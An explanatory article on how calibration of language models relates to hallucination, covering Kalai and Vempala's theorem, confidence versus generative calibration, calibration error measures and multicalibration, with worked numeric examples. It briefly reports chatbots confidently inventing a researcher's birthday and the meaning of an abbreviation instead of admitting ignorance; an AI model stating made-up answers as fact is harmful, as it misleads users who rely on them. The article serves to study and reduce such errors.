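# Calibration of generative models and what it implies about hallucination

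## Generators, claims and the idea of calibration

A generative model is a program that produces new material, such as text, by drawing at random from a probability distribution it has learned from examples. Probabilities are calibrated when they match the frequencies of the events they refer to. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a generative model produces. In the best-known result connecting calibration and hallucination, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a language model that is calibrated in a certain sense must state certain kinds of falsehoods, at a rate that can be estimated from its training text, even if every sentence of that text is true. This sounds odd at first because calibration is ordinarily a virtue in anything that gives probabilities. Most of the confusion about the result comes from the particular sense of calibration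 it uses.

### Predicting text and generating it

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole text then follows from the chain rule:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\,P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of a very simple model of queries to a dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley. The model predicts each word using only the word before it. It assigns probability 0.25 to a query starting with "I", 0.33 to "want" after "I", 0.0011 to "English" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "English" and 0.68 to the query ending there. The probability of the complete query "I want English food" is the product of these numbers,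 about 0.00003. A modern large language model uses far more of the preceding text and computes the probabilities with a neural network, but it multiplies them in the same way, so a language model is mathematically a probability distribution over texts.

A program can use that distribution to predict text or to generate it. To predict, it reads what somebody else is writing and ranks the words that may follow. To generate, it draws a word according to the same probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is making a sensible guess about how people write. A generator that writes the whole sentence with no information about such a meal uses the same probabilities, but it is making an assertion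 about the world, and it has almost certainly invented the event.

Developers usually build these models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a model to give a very large body of text as high a probability as possible, which produces a base model. This is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over texts $x$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the model's probability for $x$. The objective rewards the model for matching the text distribution, from which the training text comes, and has no term for truth. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, often by reinforcement learning on human ratings, so that it follows instructions and makes fewer errors. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives a base model and its post-trained version the same message from somebody overwhelmed with work. The base model treats the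 message as text to continue, because nothing in its training marked the message as one side of a conversation.

### Claims, true and false

The theory of hallucination is about claims, which Kalai and Vempala call "factoids". A claim is a single piece of information that a text states, true or false, regardless of the wording. The probability $g(y)$ that a model produces a claim $y$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that state it. From here on, "generator" means a model viewed as a distribution over claims. The same sum over the text distribution gives $p(y)$, which measures how often people state $y$, not how likely $y$ is to be true. A popular myth can have a high $p(y)$, while a true but dull detail from the minutes of a town meeting has a very low one.

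A hallucination is a plausible but false generated claim, and the hallucination rate is the share of generated claims that are hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In November 2025, the same group asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). All three gave wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know". ChatGPT proposed a term that sounds like statistics, Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

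Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Some compare the output with the world, some with the training data, and those who study summaries or translation compare it with a source document that the user supplies. The theorists avoid much of this disagreement by assuming that the training text contains no errors. Under that assumption, the training text never supports a false claim, so any minimum they prove for the rate of false claims also holds for the rate of unsupported claims. An unsupported claim can still be true, as when a model guesses a birthday correctly. Real training text does contain errors, and models repeat some of them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real rates to be higher than their theory requires.

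A generator that never hallucinates is also easy to build. One that always answers "I don't know" (abstention) makes no false claims, and neither does one that copies random documents from an error-free training set. Both are poor models of language. The interesting question is how many false claims result from modeling language well.

The answer depends heavily on the kind of claim. The truth of a systematic claim follows from a rule. A model that has learned how numbers work can determine that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that inequality. Spelling and grammar are also largely systematic. The standard example of an arbitrary claim, which follows from no such rule, is a stranger's birthday. If the training text does not mention it, nothing else in the text indicates which of the 365 dates is correct. Kalai and Vempala restrict their theorem to arbitrary claims and see no statistical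 reason for a model to err on systematic ones.

Models also make systematic errors, but for other reasons. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model for the task, since the program receives the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. The line between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp. If a man eats the same lunch in the same place every day, his lunches are predictable and therefore no longer arbitrary. Arbitrary facts can also be well known. No rule yields Einstein's birthday or the capital of a country, but training text repeats such facts so often that language models rarely get them wrong.

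### The weather forecaster

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, explained calibration with an example that later papers often reuse. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Plotting the actual frequency of rain against the forecast gives a calibration curve, which for a calibrated forecaster is the diagonal. A curve that departs from the diagonal is still useful, because it shows how to correct the forecasts. If it rains after only 20% of the 30% forecasts, a listener who has seen the record can treat a 30% forecast as a 20% chance of rain.

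The definition compares forecasts with outcomes over many days, so it doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a particular Tuesday, which nobody can observe and which may not mean anything. Calibration is therefore a property of a record over a particular collection of days, and no single forecast is calibrated or miscalibrated. Dawid's main theorem is that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record looks. The forecaster's certainty is therefore no evidence of calibration, which can only be judged from the record.

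Some definitions of calibration are weaker than Dawid's. One requires only that the average forecast equal the overall frequency of rain. Another requires only that the average forecast equal the frequency of rain on days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. "A calibrated model" may refer to any of these definitions.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain is calibrated too, but that forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. To see how much calibration and accuracy can differ, consider an invented example in which it rains on 30 days out of 100. Each forecaster's score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better.

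| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| Partly informed | 60% on 40 days, 24 of them wet; 10% on 60 days, 6 of them wet | Yes | 0.15 |
| Timid expert | 90% on every wet day, 10% on every dry day | No | 0.01 |
| Perfect | 100% on every wet day, 0% on every dry day | Yes | 0 |

The timid expert is miscalibrated, since it rains on all of the 90% days and none of the 10% days, but almost anyone would prefer those forecasts to the constant forecaster's. Kalai and Vempala therefore treat calibration as a minimal requirement. It is appealing because it is achievable. A perfect forecaster is also calibrated, but for many questions no one can learn to forecast perfectly from the available data, whereas simple corrections can bring almost any set of forecasts closer to calibration.

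### Why tokens are the wrong unit

The obvious way to apply calibration to a language model is to treat each next-token probability like a weather forecast. The test is whether tokens given a 30% chance of coming next do so about 30% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier evidence that base models typically do well on this test. For multiple-choice questions, the test also measures whether the model's answers are calibrated, because the whole answer is a single letter and the probability of the letter is the probability of the answer.

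In free text, the probability of a claim can differ from the probability of any single response, because many strings can make the same claim. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it gives these responses probabilities of 40%, 25% and 20%, and spreads the remainder over other cities. Its probability for the claim is then 85%, but the model doesn't output this number, so someone has to decide which strings mean the same thing and add up their probabilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. A complete sum is therefore infeasible for longer answers, and researchers estimate it instead, for instance by sampling many responses and grouping them by meaning.

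A trigram model can also be calibrated on tokens and still produce meaningless text. These models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. In the simplest version, a word's probability is the number of times the three words occur together in the training text divided by the number of times the first two do. This makes calibration almost automatic. If the model gives a word 30%, that word followed the pair 30% of the time in the training text, and the figure will roughly hold on new text of the same kind where the counts are large. Jurafsky and Martin quote output from a trigram model trained on Jane Austen, in which any three neighbouring words look fine but the whole means nothing: "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

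A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose one sentence begins with "She" and another with "He", both continue to "was completely out of", and the correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it must give both sentences the same continuations with the same probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that it is therefore wrong at least half the time across the pair. Yet if "her" and "his" follow "out of" equally often, giving them equal probability is perfectly calibrated.

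Trigram models can have good token probabilities and still produce gibberish. People worried little about hallucination in these models because gibberish rarely contains a plausible claim. Because good token probabilities don't guarantee that text is sensible or true, Kalai and Vempala define calibration over claims.

### Two things a claim's probability can match

A forecast of rain only has to match whether it rains, but the probability that goes with a claim could match either whether the claim is true or how often people make it. The ways Hu and colleagues list in which language models can be miscalibrated include both a mismatch between confidence in a claim and its correctness, and a mismatch between a model's distribution of outputs and a reference distribution. "Calibrated" therefore has two meanings for a generator. A generator has confidence calibration if, of the claims to which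 it assigns a given probability of being true, say 70%, that same share is true. It has generative calibration if the claims it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in the text distribution.

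## Confidence calibration: claims scored z are true at rate z

To test confidence calibration, someone has to attach a score to each claim and then find out which claims are true. The score $z$ is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the model's probability that the claim is true. The scores are calibrated if

$$\Pr[\text{claim is true} \mid \text{score} = z] = z$$

for every $z$ that occurs as a score. How often people make a claim plays no part in this definition. Papers on hallucination do not always keep the two kinds of calibration apart. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, explain calibration as the property that statements a model rates near q are factual at rate q. What they go on to measure is the distance between the model's output frequencies and those of the text distribution, which is a matter of generative calibration.

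The probability refers to a claim drawn at random from some collection, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the choice of collection is crucial. Scores calibrated on trivia may not be calibrated on mathematics.

As with the weather forecasts, calibration doesn't require each score to equal a "true" probability for its particular claim. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran et al., 2024) gives two reasons not to require this. First, given the exact text of a question and its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its "probability" may just be 1 or 0. Second, nobody could learn such a score in general without seeing every possible question and answer. Calibration is achievable because it averages over all the claims that share a score.

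### Measuring the error

Real scores are never perfectly calibrated, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The most popular one is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and truth rate, weighted by how often each score occurs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_z \Pr[\text{score} = z]\;\bigl|\Pr[\text{true} \mid \text{score} = z] - z\bigr|$$

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, interpret the ECE by comparing each claim's real label, "true" or "false", with a simulated one. The simulated label is drawn at random using the claim's score, so a claim scored 0.7 is labeled "true" with probability 0.7. The ECE equals the total variation distance between the real and simulated pairs of score and label, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event between the two. If the scores are calibrated, this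 distance is zero, and nobody who sees only the scores and labels can tell whether the labels are real or simulated.

The ECE is hard to estimate directly because almost every claim may have its own score, such as 0.8312, and a truth rate for a single claim means little. Researchers therefore sort the claims into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average score with its share of true claims. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that this can hide errors, since overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel.

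Gopalan and Hu show that ECE can change sharply when scores barely move. In their example, two claims are equally common, one true and one false. A score of 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the false claim's score drops to 0.499 and the true claim's rises to 0.501, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, although the new scores are slightly better. Binning makes the result depend on the arbitrary choice of how many bins to use. With an odd number of equal bins, both claims land in the middle bin and the error disappears, while an even number puts a boundary between them and the error returns. Smoother measures that treat nearby scores alike avoid the problem. It may matter less for real data than for constructed cases. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that switching between estimators changed the difference in ECE between two kinds of score by only 0.005 to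 0.027.

### Where a score comes from

The definition applies to any number between 0 and 1 that someone attaches to a claim. Language models offer several, and they often disagree.

One source of the score z is the probability of the answer given the prompt, which the model computes anyway. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Kim and Kang correct for length by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Another source is agreement between repeated samples. Nakkiran and colleagues put the same question to a model many times, have a second model reduce each response to a short answer, and use the share of the most common answer as its score. When a response contains many claims, each claim's score can be the share of other sampled responses that contain a matching claim. *DECK* (2026) proposes this extension and lists matching reworded claims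 as an open problem.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The model writes a percentage next to its answer, such as "73%", or a hedge such as "probably", which researchers translate into a number. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares both forms of stated confidence with token probabilities and with agreement between samples. Researchers can also train a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activations, which are the numbers its network computes while processing a text, and use the classifier's output as the score. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes such probing as a common approach.

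A claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the score, and even specifying the type of score may not be enough. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they measured its token probability. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The answers' correctness was unchanged, but the scores were mostly too low in the bare setting and too high in the other.

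### Average doubt and the hallucination rate

Calibrated scores determine the rate of false claims. Let $Z$ be the score of a claim that the model emits, and let $Y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Call $1-Z$ the doubt about the claim. Assume that all the emitted claims are plausible, so that every false one is a hallucination. Adding and subtracting $Z$ gives an equation that holds for any scores whatsoever:

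$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[1-Y]}_{\text{hallucination rate}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[1-Z]}_{\text{average doubt}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Z-Y]}_{\text{average overconfidence}}$$

If the scores are calibrated, $Y$ averages exactly $z$ among the claims with score $z$, so the average overconfidence among them is zero. This is true at every score, so the last term is zero and the hallucination rate equals the average doubt.

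If the scores are not calibrated, each score contributes its own gap, weighted by how often it occurs. The last term adds these gaps with their signs, so overconfidence at one score can offset underconfidence at another. The ECE adds the same gaps without their signs and can therefore never be smaller than the size of that term:

$$\bigl|\,\text{hallucination rate} - \text{average doubt}\,\bigr| \le \text{ECE}$$

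The same bound follows from a more general result in Gopalan and Hu's survey. They show that the ECE is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[b(Z)(Y-Z)]$ when $b$ assigns each score a weight between −1 and 1. Setting all the weights to 1, or all to −1, gives the bound.

Consider an invented example of a model that makes 1,000 claims and gives them three different scores.

| Score | Claims | True | False | Doubt × number of claims |
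|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.1 × 500 = 50 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 0.4 × 300 = 120 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 0.8 × 200 = 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 670 | 330 | 330 |

The scores are calibrated, and the hallucination rate and the average doubt (one minus the score) are both 33%. Anyone who trusted the scores could have calculated the number of false claims without checking any of them.

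Suppose instead that only 400 of the claims with score 0.9 are true. Their truth rate is 0.8, the gap is 0.1, and half of all claims have this score, so the ECE is 0.05. The scores have not changed, so the average doubt is still 33%, but 380 claims are now false. The hallucination rate of 38% exceeds the average doubt by 5 percentage points, the largest difference possible with this ECE, because all the miscalibration is in one direction. If 230 rather than 180 of the claims with score 0.6 were also true, the ECE would double to 0.10, but the hallucination rate would fall back to 33%, equal to the average doubt.

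A match between the average score and the fraction of claims that are true is weak evidence that claims scored z are true at rate z. It shows only that the scores add up to the number of true claims. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) takes this match as the basic meaning of calibration for any set of predictions, because it lets us forecast how many events will occur without knowing which. The stricter condition, that the two match at each score separately, matters to anyone who treats claims differently depending on their scores.

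A calibrated system's average confidence equals its expected accuracy. Engineers use this to estimate a system's accuracy on new cases when they don't have the correct answers. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes this method for medical images and finds that the estimate can be far off for rare classes, even after standard recalibration.

The estimate depends on the scores still being calibrated on the new claims, and the only evidence for that is a record of checked claims. Höltgen calculates how large the record should be. Suppose the average score exceeds the truth rate by 20 percentage points in a large population of claims. Of all possible samples of 200 claims, at most about 10% would show a gap below 5 points. For samples of 500, that limit is 0.4%. A few hundred checked claims are thus enough to detect a serious average error, if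 they are representative of the claims the model will make later.

### What calibrated scores leave open

Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who has only a calibrated score to go on does best by treating it as the real probability, whatever the decision or the stakes. Conversely, if treating scores as real probabilities is the best policy for every possible decision, the scores must be calibrated. Calibration alone does not determine how much a reader gains from the scores.

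Suppose a reader of the 1,000 claims in the table can check a claim in one minute, and relying on a false claim wastes five minutes. The best policy is to check every claim with more than 20% doubt. The reader then relies on the 500 claims with score 0.9 and checks the other 500. This takes 750 minutes: 500 for checking and 250 lost to the 50 false claims among those the reader relied on. If every score were instead 0.67, the overall share of true claims, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, like those of the forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain. The average doubt would still be 33%, but because every claim would carry that same doubt, the reader would check all of them and spend 1,000 minutes.

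The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate true claims from false ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.81 for the three scores in the table and 0.5, no better than chance, for the constant score. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 0.6, and advises researchers not to judge remedies for hallucination by their ECE. An accurate model can also get a low ECE by giving every claim the same high score. If 95% of its claims are true, a constant score of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.04. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this case but still reports the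 ECE, because it is easy to interpret and other papers use it.

The mean squared error between scores and truth values depends on both qualities. Detommaso and colleagues split it into a calibration part, which is the average squared gap between each score and the truth rate of claims with that score, and the variation in truth among claims with the same score. The calibration part is zero for both the scores in the table and the constant score, but the total error is 0.149 for the scores in the table and 0.221 for the constant.

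Scores can also be calibrated overall but wrong for every topic. Detommaso and colleagues compare questions about the capitals of US states, which models answer well, with requests for citations to theorems in functional analysis, which they answer badly. Suppose that the 300 claims with score 0.6 in the table are half capitals and half citations, and that 145 of the capitals but only 35 of the citations are true. Then 180 of the claims are true, or 60%, so the score passes the calibration test. But 77% of the citations are false, while a researcher who relied on the score would expect 40% to be false.

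This happens with real scores too. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models built mainly around English, such as LLaMA3, are calibrated only in English. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a less visible case among answers to computer-security questions. Answers scored between 70% and 80% had an average score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But of these answers, only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it had not. The two groups had almost the same average score.

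The remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a chosen collection of groups:

$$\Pr[\text{claim is true} \mid \text{score} = z,\ \text{claim is in group } g] = z \quad \text{for every } z \text{ and every group } g$$

The groups may overlap, so one claim can count both as mathematics and as school-level knowledge. When scores are calibrated within each group, the average doubt in a group equals its share of false claims, so the average doubt about citations gives the share of false citations. To calibrate scores within groups, Detommaso and colleagues start from existing scores and find the combination of group and score with the largest error, taking the combination's size into account. They shift the scores there to match the observed truth rate, and repeat until no large error remains. This also lowers the mean squared error on the data used for fitting. They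 form the groups by clustering similar prompts or by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on the written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier step. On four sets of questions, adding these groups lowered the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone.

Multicalibration requires choosing how finely to divide cases into groups. If every case is its own group, only the ideal predictor is multicalibrated, and for claims that are simply true or false, that predictor gives true claims a score of 1 and false claims a score of 0. So as the groups get smaller, requiring calibration gets closer to requiring correct answers. Small groups also contain few checked claims, so corrections based on them tend to fit noise in the data.

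Calibration guarantees nothing about a single claim. Höltgen discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie, which presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who had grouped their patients differently could have given another figure. Gopalan and Hu note that two calibrated forecasters may put the chance of rain on the same day at 60% and 30%, because each averages over a different set of days. Similarly, two calibrated methods could give scores of 0.05 and 0.4 to DeepSeek-V3's claim that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July. The claim is false, but that does not show either method is miscalibrated.

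### Hallucination as a kind of miscalibration

Hu and colleagues argue that hallucination is a common form of semantic miscalibration, in which a model's expressed confidence does not reflect the correctness of its claims. One of their examples is a model that answers, without expressing doubt, that "strawberry" contains two Rs. They offer the framework as a tool for diagnosing failures and do not claim that miscalibration is the only root cause.

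Whether they are right depends on what counts as the score. If a plain statement, without any hedge, counts as a score of 1, then a model that states everything plainly has an average doubt of zero, and its hallucination rate equals its ECE exactly. If it stated all 1,000 claims in the table this way, both would be 33%. On this reading, hallucination and miscalibration are the same quantity. The reading is also natural, since people usually take a flat statement as a confident one. Yona and colleagues likewise define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information "delivered without appropriate qualification". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts the definitions used in 91 papers, and "confident" is one of its recurring categories.

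The equality no longer holds once the model expresses doubt. If it wrote "I'm about 60% sure" next to the claims scored 0.6, and did the same for the other scores, its expressed confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but 330 claims would still be false. Yona and colleagues accept this consequence and treat a false claim with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the reader to consider rather than a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's definition counts false claims however the model words them, so hedging would not reduce the number of hallucinations. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a proof about false claims does not directly apply to unhedged ones.

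The view explains even less if the score is a token probability or the agreement between samples, which the user never sees. In the version of the example with 380 false claims, average overconfidence accounts for 5 of the 38 percentage points of error, and the scores already included the other 33 as doubt. An engineer can remove the miscalibration by changing every score of 0.9 to 0.8. This raises the average doubt to 38% and lowers the ECE to zero, but the model still makes the same 380 false claims.

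In an extreme case, a model answers every question about a stranger's birthday with a random date and gives each answer a score of 1/365. Ignoring leap years, these scores are perfectly calibrated, but about 99.7% of the answers are false. Hu and colleagues concede that even a calibrated model errs, and that three in ten of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are wrong. They think the purpose of calibrated confidence is to guide decisions. The scores make false claims rarer only if someone acts on them, for example by having the model withhold low-scoring claims.

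Hu and colleagues also reply to the objection that hallucination has its own causes and remedies, such as retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. They call such remedies patches because the model's confidence in its own knowledge remains miscalibrated. That may be so, but a model that looks up a birthday before answering will make fewer false claims even if its scores are badly off, whereas recalibration changes only the scores.

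## Generative calibration: claims are produced as often as they occur in text

Kalai and Vempala define calibration in terms of $g(y)$, the probability that the generator produces the claim $y$, rather than a separate score. An engineer can therefore change generative calibration only by changing how often the model makes each claim.

### Averaging within groups

Kalai and Vempala assume for simplicity that each document states at most one claim, and they treat a document without a claim as stating a special empty one. Both $g$ and $p$ then add up to 1 over a finite set of claims. To check whether a generator is calibrated:

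1. Group the claims by $g(y)$, so that two claims share a group if the generator produces them with the same probability. Write $B_z$ for the group with probability $z$.
2. Replace each claim's $p(y)$ with the average of $p$ over its group. The result is called a coarsening of $p$:

$$\bar p(y) = \frac{p(B_z)}{|B_z|} \quad \text{for every } y \text{ in } B_z$$

3. Compare. The generator is calibrated if $g(y) = \bar p(y)$ for every claim.

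Here $p(B_z)$ is the total probability of the group under the text distribution and $|B_z|$ is the number of claims in it. Since the generator produces all the claims in a group equally often, the plain average over the group is also the average over generated claims. The condition can therefore be written in a form that resembles the one for confidence calibration:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\,[\,p(y) \mid g(y) = z\,] = z \quad \text{for every } z \text{ that occurs}$$

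Under the original, slightly looser definition, $g$ is calibrated if it equals a coarsening of $p$ under any grouping. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this is equivalent to grouping by $g$, because if $g$ averages $p$ over some other set of groups, merging the groups with the same average changes none of the averages.

### A world of six claims

Suppose there are only six claims, A to F. Claims A to D are true. A appears in 40% of documents, and B, C and D appear in 20% each. Claims E and F are false and appear in none. The table shows five generators for this world. The "Mis" column gives each generator's miscalibration, which is zero if the generator is calibrated.

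| Generator | A | B | C | D | E (false) | F (false) | Mis | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Sorted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 20% |
| Uniform | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 33% |
| Skewed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10% |

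The Mixed generator has two groups. A and B have an average $p$ of (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3, and the other four claims have an average of (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1. Both averages equal the probabilities that the generator uses, so it is calibrated. It also makes a false claim 20% of the time, because it produces each claim in the second group with probability 0.1 and two of those claims are false. The Sorted generator, which has the same first group but separates C and D from E and F, is also calibrated and never hallucinates.

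So calibration alone does not force a generator to make false claims. The Exact generator, which reproduces the text distribution perfectly, is calibrated and makes none. But to build it or the Sorted generator, a developer has to know that C and D occur in text and E and F don't. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination concerns whether a model can learn this from a limited amount of text.

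The Uniform generator requires no such knowledge, because all six claims form one group with an average $p$ of 1/6, whatever the text distribution is. It resembles a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain, except that the forecaster has to know that frequency. In a realistic world, where false claims vastly outnumber true ones, a uniform generator would be calibrated but almost always wrong.

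Any way of dividing the six claims into groups yields a calibrated generator. There are 203 ways, although some yield the same generator. These generators can blur the text distribution but never sharpen it, since an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. The Skewed generator sharpens the distribution, producing A and B 80% of the time although they make up only 60% of the text.

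### The size of the error

Miscalibration, written $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$, is the total variation distance between the generator and the coarsened text distribution. This is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |\bar p(y) - g(y)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z} |p(B_z) - g(B_z)|$$

The two sums are equal because $\bar p$ and $g$ are both constant within a group, so only the group totals matter. The Skewed generator gives A and B a total of 0.8, compared with 0.6 in the text, and gives the other four claims a total of 0.2, compared with 0.4 in the text. Each total differs by 0.2, and half the sum of these differences is 0.2.

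Since no set of claims can differ in probability by more than the total variation distance, the set $H$ of false claims gives a bound that holds for every generator:

$$\bigl|\,\text{hallucination rate} - \bar p(H)\,\bigr| \le \mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$$

The quantity $\bar p(H)$ is the probability that false claims receive when $p$ is averaged within the generator's groups. It corresponds to average doubt for confidence scores, and Mis replaces the ECE as the error term. For both the Mixed and the Skewed generator, $\bar p(H)$ is 0.2. The Mixed generator must hallucinate at exactly that rate because its Mis is zero. The Skewed generator could have any rate from 0% to 40%, and its actual rate is 10%.

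Miscalibration lowers the hallucination rate here, but can also raise it. For example, a generator that produces only E and F, each half the time, has a Mis of 1 and is always wrong.

A generator is also miscalibrated if it never produces some of the claims that occur in the text, and its Mis is then at least the total probability of those claims in the text. For example, a generator that produces only A and B, half the time each, never produces a false claim, but it omits C and D and its Mis is 0.4. A calibrated generator must therefore give some probability to every claim that people state, however rarely.

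### Why bins matter

A real model seldom gives two claims exactly the same probability. If every claim is alone in its group, averaging does nothing, and Mis is just the distance between $g$ and $p$. If the Mixed generator's probabilities shift slightly, to 0.301, 0.299, 0.101, 0.1005, 0.0995 and 0.099, its behaviour is practically the same, but its Mis jumps from 0 to 0.2975. As with the ECE, the usual fix is to put claims with similar probabilities into one bin.

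Equal-width bins suit confidence scores but not claim probabilities, which can differ by many orders of magnitude. In an appendix, Kalai and Vempala define logarithmic bins, whose edges are powers of $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one bin runs from about 0.282 to 0.314 and another from 0.098 to 0.109. These two bins contain all six shifted probabilities, and Mis falls to 0.0025, which comes from the small variation of $g$ within each bin.

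The appendix also defines the generative calibration error, which ignores that variation and compares only the bin totals:

$$\mathrm{GCE}_\varepsilon(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{bins } B} |p(B) - g(B)|$$

For the shifted generator it is zero. In general, GCE never exceeds Mis computed with the same bins, and is at most $\varepsilon$ below it. This is because probabilities within a bin differ by a factor of at most $1-\varepsilon$, so replacing each one with the bin's average moves at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the total. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the only bins are the original groups, and the two measures are equal.

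Bins that are too wide make the test meaningless. With a single bin, both totals are 1, so GCE is zero for every generator, including the one that produces only E and F. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) describes the condition as stronger when the claims are divided more finely. As the bins get finer, the generator has to approach the text distribution everywhere.

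In their main text, Kalai and Vempala use adaptive bins instead. They sort the claims by $g(y)$ and cut the list into $b$ bins, each holding roughly $1/b$ of what the generator produces. Mis with $b$ bins is the distance between $g$ and the average of $p$ over each bin. Too few bins cause the opposite problem here. With one bin, Mis is the distance between $g$ and the uniform distribution, regardless of $p$, so even the Exact generator scores 1/3. A zero guarantees calibration for any number of bins, but a calibrated generator is sure to get a zero only when $1/b$ is no larger than the smallest nonzero $g(y)$. Five bins are enough for the Exact generator, while a model whose rarest claim has a probability of one in a billion would need a billion. In the conference version of their paper, Kalai and Vempala remark that this measure is zero exactly when $g$ is calibrated, whatever the number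 of bins, but the one-bin case shows that a calibrated generator can score above zero.

The choice of bins matters less for the theory than for measurement. Kalai and Vempala's proof works with any bins chosen without looking at $p$, although the value of the error term depends on the bins.

### Frequency, not truth

The Mixed generator shows how much the two definitions of calibration differ. It produces C, D, E and F with probability 0.1 each, and each makes up 10% of the text on average, as generative calibration requires. But C and D are true and E and F are false, so claims produced with probability 0.1 are true half the time. Claims produced with probability 0.3 are always true.

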